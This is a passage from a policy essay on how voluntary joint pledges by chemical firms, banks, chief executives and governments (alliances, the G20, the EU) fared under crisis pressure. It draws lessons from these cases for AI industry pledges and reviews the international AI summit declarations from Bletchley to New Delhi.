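Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. After the program began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing outside attention to them.

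Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted that this settled the matter. Few firms joined or left during those years, so the version that accounted for fixed differences depended on a small number of cases. Firms that expected trouble cleaning up might also have joined to get help, which would make the program look worse than it was. To address these problems, they used conditions at a firm's other plants, which could make the firm more likely to join without directly affecting the plant under study. For example, if regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, membership becomes cheaper for Dow, but that shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana releases.

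Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equals about four years of lost progress. In their earlier draft, which covered somewhat fewer plants, the increase was 7 to 9% in several versions of the analysis and applied only to air pollution relative to a plant's size. The exact figure therefore deserves little trust, but neither study found that members cut pollution faster.

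A pledge might make pollution worse by acting as a kind of insurance. King and Lenox describe a "smoke screen" that makes firms look alike, so outsiders can't easily tell which ones deserve pressure. A firm that has an accident can also point to its membership as evidence that it wasn't negligent. A firm with this protection has less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

#### Fewer accidents

The results for accidents are much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates show a reduction, but its true size is uncertain.

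The difference between pollution and accidents makes some sense, because an explosion gets on television and hurts the reputation of every chemical company, while few people notice a plant's routine releases. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured this shared damage by tracking chemical companies' share prices after accidents at other firms. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share price of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the program began.

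The protection appeared when the firm that had the accident was a member, and it helped non-members as much as members. Barnett and King think it came from openness, since members let local officials tour their plants and helped each other respond to emergencies. This is fairly good evidence that a display of unity can be valuable in itself. It also shows why critics worry about such displays, because investors grew calmer about the industry even though members weren't cutting pollution any faster than non-members.

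#### What certification changed

By 2002 the association was defending itself against King and Lenox's findings by pointing to its reforms. It had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security program that outsiders would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to get certified by a third party, which critics had long said the program needed.

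Third-party certification doesn't seem to have helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

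Nash's description of the earlier voluntary reviews suggests one reason. The reviewers checked, for example, that a company had a written plan for a chemical spill in transit, but not whether the plan worked. If the later audits were similar, a company could pass by keeping its paperwork in order. About half of the members had also been through a voluntary review by July 2000, so the new rule may have changed less than it seems. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the most serious process accidents since 2017. Without figures for non-members, though, nobody can tell whether the program caused the fall.

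#### What the members had agreed to

Members had quite different ideas of what they had signed. Nash summarizes interviews that researchers conducted at 16 mid-sized firms in 1995. Some managers said the program had done little except make them write down what they already did. Others called it a "whole new way of thinking", and their firms had invested heavily in it. Many thought its only purpose was to communicate with the neighbors.

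The 16 firms agreed most about what other companies should do, and all of them had started to audit the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals. The distributors, tired of so many separate inspections, set up their own code with compulsory outside checks, and their association expelled at least twelve companies for refusing to take part. Chemical companies could enforce standards on distributors because they could take their business elsewhere, but they had no such leverage over each other.

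The program probably never constrained its members on pollution, but it seems to have constrained them on accidents and the treatment of distributors. No later crisis is known to have broken that constraint.

Like the AI pledges, Responsible Care began in response to public fear, was led by a few prominent companies, and let signers set their own targets and report on themselves. If the resemblance holds, AI pledges would probably do most to prevent incidents that would embarrass the whole industry, and least about dangers that build up unseen inside one company. But the chemical industry was much easier to study, because it had over a thousand non-members for comparison and a legal duty to report pollution. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers have no equivalent duty to report the main things their pledges cover.

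### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

A real crisis tested the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in April 2021 with 43 banks under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative (UNEP FI). *Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (2021), the UNEP FI text that the banks signed, committed them to cutting the greenhouse gas emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, in line with a warming limit of 1.5°C. They had 18 months to set targets for 2030 and had to publish their progress every year. The detailed guidelines were "comply-or-explain", so a bank could depart from one if it gave its reasons.

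At first the promise didn't cover the bonds and shares that banks help companies sell to other investors. BankTrack, a group that campaigns against harmful bank lending, complained at the launch that a bank could join without promising to do anything immediately about its fossil fuel finance. The banks also wrote that they expected governments to keep their own climate promises, suggesting that the banks' commitment was conditional, but they didn't say what would happen if governments failed to do so.

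The alliance had its hundredth member by January 2022, which UNEP FI (2022) said far exceeded its expectations. Membership peaked at nearly 150, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

As with Responsible Care, the members weren't the cleanest firms. In an earlier version of their work on European banks, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez found that the largest banks, and those already most exposed to polluting industries, were especially likely to make climate commitments. Agencies that rate companies' environmental and social records then gave these banks better scores.

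#### The departures

Membership first became risky in the United States, where some lawmakers alleged that it broke antitrust rules, according to Reuters in *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). If competing banks agree to lend less to oil companies, a hostile lawyer can call that a boycott. The threat became more serious in November 2024, when Donald Trump won the presidential election on a promise of more drilling.

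The alliance came apart over about ten months:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | The six largest American banks leave, beginning with Goldman Sachs. |
| Early 2025 | Five leading Canadian banks follow within weeks. |
| 15 April 2025 | The alliance announces that members have voted for weaker rules. Triodos, a Dutch bank, leaves the same day. |
| July 2025 | HSBC becomes the first large British bank to leave. |
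| 27 August 2025 | The alliance pauses its work and asks members to vote on ending membership altogether. |
| 3 October 2025 | Members vote to close it immediately. |

American banks faced the same politicians at the same time, and Canadian banks do a lot of business in the United States. The banks may therefore have been responding to the same pressure rather than copying each other, even though the collapse looks like one in which each breach made the next less shameful.

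The April vote was an attempt to keep the alliance together by asking less of its members. They would now aim for "well below 2°C" while striving for 1.5°C, according to ABN AMRO's *NZBA loosens climate ambitions*. The alliance encouraged members to set targets but no longer required them to do so, or to explain why they had ignored a guideline. Its chair told Reuters that the change reflected how slowly the wider economy was moving (Furness, 2025, *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*).

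The concession failed because the American banks were under political attack for belonging to the alliance, however little it required of them. Weaker rules make a promise easier to keep, but they don't help members who are attacked simply for belonging to a coalition. The new rules also drove away Triodos, which left in protest at the weaker guidelines, according to a BusinessGreen report linked from its article *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements*.

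#### Had the pledge changed any lending?

The best evidence comes from shortly before the exodus. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used official European records of bank loans to examine whether banks that made net-zero commitments then lent less to polluters or persuaded their borrowers to pollute less. A bank could keep its commitment either way.

Banks with net-zero commitments didn't cut lending to the sectors they had singled out, and they didn't finance more renewable energy projects. Companies that borrowed from them were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

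*Walking the Talk?* (2025) provides contrary evidence from interviews with 644 chief executives and heads of credit at banks in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices than others, and a linked survey of 4,719 firms found that their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. This may well be a selection effect. Small banks with no climate staff may also learn more from a pledge than large European banks do.

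The loan records suggest that the pledge had done little to constrain lending at most large members, so the pressure of 2025 probably didn't remove an effective constraint. This is not certain, because the records cover European lending, while the first banks to leave were American. Members had also promised to hit their targets by 2030, so some may have planned to change their lending after the period the researchers could observe.

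The banks' actions after leaving fit this reading fairly well. The Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reported in early 2025 that Wells Fargo had dropped its net-zero goal and its 2030 targets, but the other five large American banks had kept theirs. HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* called the bank "resolute" in its ambition for 2050. Singapore's three main banks also said they would carry on, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025). A bank can easily keep a target that doesn't affect whom it lends to. Wells Fargo is the best candidate for a broken constraint, but confirming that would take evidence that its lending changed while the targets were in force.

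#### Two disagreements

Campaigners and the alliance had disagreed for years about whether a member could keep financing new fossil fuel projects. Campaign groups thought such financing contradicted the pledge, and they published research on members that provided it. UNEP FI replied that it welcomed the research but had to balance ambition against practical concerns, and it pointed to the timetable for setting targets. The pledge's text did not settle the question, and banks that disagreed about it had all been able to sign.

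The crisis also exposed a disagreement among the members about what the alliance was for. Triodos wanted common rules demanding enough to mean something, while many others were content with technical advice that each bank could use as it liked. Only that advice survived the vote in October. ESG Dive (2025) reported that the alliance would become a source of guidance with no members.

AI developers could face the same trouble. They too are competitors jointly promising to turn down some business, so antitrust law is a risk, and a political shift in Washington could quickly make membership a liability. They are better placed for now because the American president sponsored their latest accord. But there are far fewer of them, so each departure would matter more. The bank alliance lasted for months after its American members left, while a pledge among six AI companies would mean much less if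 even one of the leaders withdrew.

The comparison between banks and AI developers is weaker when it comes to who gets hurt. A bank that finances a coal plant adds a little to a global problem and will probably never be blamed for a particular flood. An AI developer that releases a dangerous model might injure its own customers and be sued by them, which gives it a reason for caution that the banks lacked.

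### The Business Roundtable statement

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, had officially held since 1997 that a company exists mainly to serve its shareholders. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement committing to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and local communities as well as shareholders. The press treated the statement as a historic change.

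The statement contained no targets and no guidance for when these groups wanted different things. In good times, a company can often satisfy all of them. The coronavirus pandemic arrived about seven months after the statement, and many companies had to decide who would bear the losses. A company that kept idle workers on the payroll was spending money that would otherwise have gone to shareholders or protected it from bankruptcy.

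Tyler Wry, a management scholar at Wharton, compared signers with similar companies that hadn't signed. *Beware of Corporate Promises* (Jerry Useem, The Atlantic, 2020) reports his finding that signers were almost 20% more likely to announce layoffs or furloughs, and less likely to donate to relief efforts or offer customers discounts. The consultancy KKS Advisors also assessed how large companies treated their workers and communities during the pandemic, and found that signers did no better than the rest.

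These comparisons can't prove that signing made companies behave worse, because the pandemic hurt hotels and airlines far more than software companies, and even a careful comparison might not fully account for that. But if the statement had been a meaningful constraint, signers should have treated their workers at least somewhat better than similar companies did, and there is no sign that they did.

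#### What the signers' own documents showed

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked companies that had signed who approved the decision to join. Of the 48 that answered, only one said that its board had. The chief executives of the other 47 had apparently made a promise about their companies' basic purpose without asking the board, which has the authority to set it. A company that meant to change its purpose would presumably have told its directors.

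In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita reviewed the governance documents of more than a hundred signers over the two years after the statement. Many companies updated their guidelines in that time, but they generally added nothing that improved the position of employees or communities. Most companies' guidelines still put shareholders first. Companies also continued to pay directors in ways that tied their interests closely to the share price.

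The most revealing documents were about forty proposals from shareholders who took the promise seriously and asked signers to explain how they would carry it out. Most of the companies replied that joining the statement didn't require them to change anything, and none accepted that it required them to treat workers or communities differently. This latent disagreement was unusual because the signers mostly agreed with each other, while their audience had understood the statement differently.

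A defender of the signers could explain the unchanged documents by saying that the signers had always treated their workers and suppliers well, and that the statement only described what they already did. But then the pledge constrained nobody. A better defense is that governance documents are a poor guide to conduct, and that seven months was too short for a new idea of corporate purpose to affect how managers behave. Even so, the pandemic can't have broken much of a constraint if most signers believed they had never accepted one.

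The Roundtable statement most resembles the broadest AI texts, such as the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which express shared values without saying who must give something up. It is a poor guide to the Seoul commitments, because anyone could check whether a company had published a safety framework by the deadline. However, the AI companies that signed in 2023 promised both to manage the dangers of their models and to use AI to help with society's greatest challenges. They didn't say which should come first if a model that could speed up medical research also turned out to be dangerous.

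Bebchuk and Tallarita's method would work well on AI pledges, even before a crisis. Researchers could ask each signer whether its board approved the pledge and whether it then rewrote its procedure for launching models. Investors in a listed AI company could also file a proposal asking what the pledge obliges the company to do, and might get a franker answer than reporters did at the signing.

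## What governments did when a crisis tested their joint promises

Governments have made joint promises for much longer than banks or AI companies, and keeping some of those promises requires far greater sacrifice. A state that honors a military alliance may lose thousands of soldiers in another country's war. Wars are also well documented, so political scientists can count how often allies came to each other's aid.

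### Military alliances in war

In an early study in 1980, the political scientist Alan Sabrosky examined wars between 1816 and 1965 and found that states honored their alliances only 27% of the time, according to Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a review for Norway's defense research institute. A footnote in the review gives 20%, but 27% is closer to the rate of about 25% in other summaries of the early research.

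Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, were puzzled that leaders would negotiate treaties that fail three times out of four. They read the treaties and found that many promised less than earlier researchers had assumed. Some applied only to an attack by a particular state or in a particular region. Others obliged an ally to consult or stay neutral, but not to fight.

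They therefore counted differently:

1. They looked for wars in which one of the states fighting belonged to an alliance.
2. They checked whether the war met the conditions in the treaty, and dropped the case if it didn't.
3. They asked whether the ally had done what it promised, which sometimes meant staying out.

By this count, states kept their promises 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1945.

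An invented example shows how much it can matter to check what each treaty required. Suppose ten states, each with one ally, go to war, and three of the allies join them, a rate of 30%. Of the seven allies that stayed out, four had treaties that didn't cover this kind of war, two had promised only to remain neutral, and one broke a promise to fight. If we leave out the four whose treaties didn't apply, the same behavior means that five of the six remaining allies kept their promises, or 83%.

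Real treaties contain these limits. The United States belonged to SEATO, a defense pact for Southeast Asia, but had promised to fight only against communist aggression. SEATO therefore didn't oblige it to act when Pakistan, another member, went to war with India in 1971. But the United States had also signed an agreement with Pakistan in 1959, which Storm thinks did commit it to Pakistan's defense. A researcher who read only one of the two treaties would misjudge what the United States had promised.

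The higher rate is still only partly reassuring. Part of the improvement comes from counting promises to stay out of a war, which are usually easier to keep than promises to join one. In 2018 Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied the same method to wars up to 2003 and found that allies kept their promises 50% of the time. The rate was 41% for alliances that included a promise to defend the other members.

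Governments kept their promises to defend an ally far less often from 1945 onward than before, and most of the broken promises date from that later period. Storm's figures imply that allies honored 36 of the 59 defense commitments tested by war between 1816 and 1944 (61%), but only 6 of the 43 tested between 1945 and 2003 (14%). The Cato Institute's *Uncle Sucker* cites a study that found a similar fall for all commitments, from 66% to 22%.

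Chiba, Johnson and Leeds published the newest estimate of how often states honor their alliances in November 2025. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, they tried several definitions of reliability and concluded that, over two hundred years, states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances whose obligations were triggered by war. They also found that reliability declined after 1945, mainly in alliances with many members, but a small number of closely related cases accounts for the decline.

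| Study | Period | What it counted | Share honored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Whether allies did what the treaty said | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same, over a longer period | 50% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | Several definitions | About two thirds |

#### Help that doesn't count

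Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data contain no case since 1945 in which the United States honored an alliance. Storm found this hard to reconcile with the fact that most of those alliances have lasted, and examined each case.

Only five cases remained after Storm removed those in which the United States had no duty to defend anyone or was the country that needed help. Two of the five come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have kept one promise without breaking the other.

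In 1958, China shelled islands held by Taiwan's government. The American navy escorted supply ships there, and Taiwan kept the islands. But under the definition used in this research, a state joins a war only if it loses at least 100 soldiers in battle or contributes at least 1,000 troops to the fighting. Escorting ships, supplying weapons and patrolling with warships don't count, even if they end the crisis.

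Whether the treaty required more is also debatable. Like most American defense treaties of the period, it obliged each side to "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with its constitution. The text doesn't specify how, when or on what scale. President Eisenhower was wary of limiting the country's options, so the vagueness was probably deliberate. Taiwan could interpret the phrase as a promise to fight, while Washington could take it to require only some kind of response.

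#### Why strong alliances drop out of the count

Attackers prefer to fight countries whose allies won't defend them. Suppose eight of ten alliances would hold in a war. If attackers target the two weak ones and, by misjudgment, one strong one, only one of the three alliances tested will have held, although eight of the ten would have.

The record since 1945 fits this explanation. Of the 265 defense alliances in the main dataset, 161 date from 1945 or later, yet wars tested only 19% of the alliances active after that year, compared with 53% in the earlier period. NATO doesn't appear among the tests. Its members have invoked their mutual defense clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the dataset excludes that case because a terrorist group carried out the attacks.

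Some direct evidence also suggests that alliances deter attacks. In *Defense Pacts*, Johnson and Leeds (2011) studied agreements around the world from 1816 to 2001 and found that states with defense pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The selection effect is a problem here too. *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (2019) points out that an ally's perceived reliability may affect both whether a state signs a pact with it and whether an enemy attacks, so a dependable ally might have deterred the enemy without a treaty.

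There is also an opposite bias. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* finds that unreliable alliances are especially likely to be targeted, but that their disputes are the least likely to escalate. A state that doubts its ally may give the other side what it wants, in which case there is no war and the alliance's failure isn't counted. The published rates probably still understate how reliable alliances are, but nobody knows by how much.

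A record of kept promises can be just as misleading as a record of broken ones. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like unusually faithful allies only because they tend to live in peaceful neighborhoods, where partners rarely call on them for help. A count of broken AI pledges would be misleading in both ways, because governments and rivals will pressure the signers they expect to give in, and signers that nobody has pressured will look principled.

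### The G20's promise not to raise trade barriers

On 15 November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Washington. They wanted to avoid repeating the 1930s, when countries raised tariffs against each other and made the Depression worse. They promised to "refrain from raising new barriers" to trade or investment for the next twelve months, but set no penalty for breaking the promise.

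India raised import duties on some steel products three days later. Russia raised its tariffs on imported cars in January. In March 2009 the World Bank published Gamberoni and Newfarmer's *Trade protection*, which found that 17 members of the G20 had already introduced a total of 47 measures that restricted trade. Poorer members tended to use tariffs and import licenses, while richer ones mostly subsidized their own industries, as the United States did when it agreed to lend $17.4 billion to General Motors and Chrysler.

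Most of the group broke the literal terms of the promise within four months. They may not all have thought so, because the leaders hadn't defined a barrier. World trade rules let a country impose an "antidumping" duty on goods that a foreign firm sells at unfairly low prices, so a government that did this could believe it was enforcing the rules. An American loan to a carmaker doesn't keep Japanese cars out, but it helps the American firm compete against them. Finance ministers had presumably known for years that they disagreed about whether such measures were barriers.

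#### The trade war that didn't happen

The count of seventeen violators does not show how serious the violations were, because it treats a new license for imported toys much like a general tariff increase. The economist Bernard Hoekman wrote in an article published by the IMF (2012) that world trade fell sharply at the end of 2008 and recovered quickly, and that tariffs did not increase overall during the crisis. Bown (2018) examined detailed G20 data through 2016 in *Trade Policy Toward Supply Chains After the Great Recession* and found no evidence of significant changes in the tariffs that members charged, but a modest increase in other kinds of import protection.

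World trade law can explain only part of this restraint. Each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has agreed to a ceiling for its tariffs, but many charge much less. A country with a ceiling of 40% and a tariff of 10% can quadruple the tariff without breaking WTO law. Governments had a great deal of this legal room in 2008, and the G20 promise applied to tariff increases within it. They left most of the room unused while their factories were closing, which is the best argument that the promise helped.

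But governments may not have wanted to raise tariffs that far. A policy brief from the Washington International Trade Association (WITA, 2021) attributes their restraint to global supply chains. A carmaker that buys parts from six countries doesn't want its government to tax them. The brief notes that many developing countries had cut their tariffs voluntarily. When imports seriously hurt an industry, several of them raised tariffs temporarily, but not as far as WTO law allowed. Average tariffs worldwide kept falling until at least 2018. This suggests that *y*₀, what governments would have done without the promise, was already fairly restrained.

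Governments could also cut interest rates and spend heavily to keep people in work, which reduced the demand for tariffs. Most governments in the early 1930s had been unable or unwilling to do so.

The promise may have affected how governments protected their industries. Brookings' *Protectionism Exposed* reports that governments imposed 31% more antidumping duties and similar measures in the first half of 2009 than a year earlier. Companies' requests for them had already risen by 34% in 2008. An antidumping duty on one kind of steel pipe gets little attention compared with a general tariff increase, which would have been an obvious breach. The independent monitoring project Global Trade Alert argued that official counts missed many of these "murky" measures. The Center for Global Development's *Trade Growth Is Slowing; Is Protectionism to Blame?* says that the counts did miss some, but that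 including them probably would not change the order of magnitude of the trade affected.

The G20 promise probably helped by reassuring members. Most were willing to avoid raising tariffs as long as the others did the same, which is when a joint promise can work without penalties. It also helped that members mostly let each other's small breaches pass. If every government had matched every new duty, the 47 measures could have started the trade war that the leaders feared.

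In London on 2 April 2009, the leaders extended the promise to the end of 2010. Having seen breaches, they also asked the WTO and other bodies to report publicly on whether they were keeping it. They kept renewing it for years. In March 2018, while the latest renewal was still in force, the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum. Its government now thought tariffs were good for the country whatever anyone else did, so other countries' promises of restraint could not dissuade it. Other members retaliated, and the leaders let the promise lapse at the end of the year.

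### Export bans in the European Union

Members of the European Union had promised each other much more than G20 members had. Their treaties forbid them to restrict exports to one another, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a government to court for doing so. But since 1957 the treaties have allowed exceptions to protect human health. In early 2020 the coronavirus reached Italy, hospitals ran short of masks, and several governments decided that this exception allowed them to restrict exports.

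| Date in 2020 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 February | Italy asks for masks through the EU's civil protection mechanism. No member offers any. |
| 3 March | France requisitions the masks on its territory. |
| 4 March | Germany bans most exports of protective medical equipment, including exports to other EU members. |
| 10 March | Italy's ambassador to the EU, Maurizio Massari, complains in Politico that not one EU country has responded. |
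| 12 March | A plane carrying Chinese medical supplies and staff lands in Rome. |
| 15 March | A Commission regulation requires permits for exports of protective equipment from the EU. |
| 19 March | Germany lifts its ban, and the Commission sets up a common stockpile. |
| 16 April | Commission president Ursula von der Leyen offers Italy a "heartfelt apology" on Europe's behalf. |

When Italy asked for help through the EU's civil protection mechanism, no other member responded. This did the most damage to the EU's reputation, but it broke no rule, because the mechanism only passes requests on to the other members, and each decides whether to help. The mechanism had worked for floods and forest fires, which rarely strike every member at once. The virus threatened them all in the same month. Their governments had talked about solidarity for decades but had never agreed on whether it meant giving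 away masks they might soon need themselves.

The export bans were a more serious breach because a binding law covered them. France and Germany could cite the health exception, but the EU's court accepts such restrictions only if they are proportionate. The Commission told governments that a simple ban would fail this test because it didn't direct masks to the people who most needed them. The bans also disrupted trade between other members. For example, the French requisition applied to masks that the Swedish company Mölnlycke stored in Lyon, including some meant for Italy and Spain.

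#### How the Commission got the bans lifted

The Commission could have sued, but the case would have lasted far longer than the shortage. It had more success with a rule that addressed the reason for the bans.

A German health official might have been willing to let masks go to an Italian hospital. But once the masks crossed the border, a dealer could resell them to the highest bidder anywhere in the world, leaving Germany with fewer masks and Italy with no more than before. The regulation of 15 March made this much harder by requiring a government's permission to export such equipment from the EU. Germany could then let masks go to its neighbors with less risk that they would be resold outside the EU, and it did so four days later.

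The Commission was also buying equipment jointly for most member states and paying most of the cost of the new stockpile. Deliveries were slow, so these schemes can't have relieved the shortage in March. They may still have made it easier for ministers to tell voters that allowing mask exports was part of a plan.

Germany's export ban lasted 15 days. By late April, the WTO counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports because of the pandemic, and many kept the restrictions for months. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that EU membership did constrain governments, though only after they had broken the rules.

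Countries outside the EU bore part of the burden of this repair. The regulation at first applied to exports to Norway and Switzerland, whose economies are closely tied to the EU's, and the Commission had to exempt them within days. Serbia, which had applied to join the EU, was not exempted until late April. On the day the regulation appeared, Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, called European solidarity a fairy tale and said he was looking to China for help.

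### Who broke ranks first, and what brought them back

The first governments to break these promises were often the ones best placed to do so. Russia did not belong to the WTO in 2008, so no ceiling limited its car tariffs. India did belong, but its ceilings were generally well above the tariffs it charged, which left it room to raise them. In 2020 France and Germany had masks and mask factories to protect, while a small country with neither could hardly break its promise by withholding masks. A survey of governments' attitudes in January 2020 would probably have ranked both France and Germany among the EU's firmest supporters.

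Leeds found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that states fulfilled their alliance commitments about 75% of the time. Large changes in a state's military power, whether gains or losses, were among the strongest predictors of a violation. A state may no longer need its ally if it has doubled its strength since signing, or may be unable to help if it has lost half its army.

A joint promise can fail in a crisis for two reasons. The signers may never have agreed on what the text required, as with the G20's "barriers" and the EU's health exception. Careful drafting could expose that disagreement before a crisis. Or a signer may have meant what it signed and later changed its position. Better drafting won't help with that, but checking whether each signer still wants what it wanted when it signed might, especially in an industry where a company's position can change completely within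 a year.

The EU recovered because the Commission removed the fear that had led members to defect and already had the legal power to issue a common rule within days. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance tried to win members back by loosening its rules, but looser rules didn't address the political attacks driving them out. The G20 had no body like the Commission, but its members' breaches were small and most members still wanted the promise to hold, so the promise lasted until a large member stopped supporting it.

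AI developers that have signed joint pledges are more like the G20 than the EU. If one of them resumed dangerous work because it feared a rival already had, the others would need a way to show within days that the rival had not. Nobody now has the authority to make the rival open its records, unless a government steps in.

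## How governments' joint AI statements have fared from Bletchley to New Delhi

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four summits on AI and issued at least one joint statement at each. None of the statements is binding, and the signers have changed a good deal from one to the next.

| Statement | Signers | Leading AI powers that stayed out | Closest thing to an obligation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
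| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Cooperate to understand the risks and act "as appropriate" |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | Promote cooperation among safety institutes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | Start a global dialogue on AI governance |
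| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None | Take note of several voluntary initiatives |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The wording of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) helps explain how the United States and China could both sign it. Each country would build its own policies on AI risk, and the signers recognized that these "may differ based on national circumstances". A government could keep its promise by attending meetings and supporting some research. But the signers also agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. If displays of unity are useful because they show that rivals see the same danger, that agreement was probably the most valuable part of the text.

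The Seoul summit six months later produced separate statements from leaders and ministers, both included in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed neither. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that Chinese representatives joined the discussion at the ministers' meeting. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government said it looked forward to working with China but did not explain China's absence from the list of signatories.

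China joined neither the leaders' statement nor the ministers'. The leaders called for the protection of "democratic values", which would have been awkward for Beijing, but the ministers' statement doesn't contain that phrase. It was more specific than the Bletchley text. The ministers named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They also accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of models developed in their countries, and set themselves a deadline for one task. China may have stayed out because signing meant agreeing to more than it had at Bletchley, but this is a guess.

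### Two refusals in Paris and two returns in New Delhi

The Paris statement required very little of its signers, and the United States and the United Kingdom still refused to sign it. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signers favour AI that is open, inclusive and safe, and welcome work on its energy use. They also reaffirm a commitment to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel at the United Nations.

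The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the statement but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States. A British AI trade body welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

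The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reasons for refusing to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Americans disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity and diversity. If both accounts are right, the other government that refused had a different objection, which was that the text had too little substance.

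This is a problem for the simple version of the display view, in which governments sign anything that requires nothing of them. Signing also shows whose side a government is on, and an administration that campaigns against international bodies hurts itself politically by endorsing one. American banks had the same political trouble over belonging to their climate alliance.

The United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the Paris statement, both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers, four more than on the day of the declaration's release, and also includes China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". It drops the Paris references to gender equality, linguistic diversity and international governance, and adds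 phrases about "respecting national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures". These changes removed most of what the Americans had reportedly objected to, but they did not address Britain's stated complaint, since the New Delhi text is even less specific about governance and national security than the Paris one. Britain signed it anyway, which makes its explanation for not signing in Paris look incomplete.

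The day before the declaration came out, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also advised countries against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic". His government then endorsed the declaration, which could itself fairly be called purely symbolic. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the endorsement noteworthy after the US refusal in Paris, but it didn't require the administration to change any position. China also endorsed the declaration, though Time described it as "all but absent" from the summit.

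Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that the New Delhi summit's official outcome left out loss of control and national security risks, which delegates had discussed "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was glad that the summit had produced any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

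### The promise to define severe risk

The Seoul ministers promised to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. This is the only promise in these texts that an outsider can check against a date.

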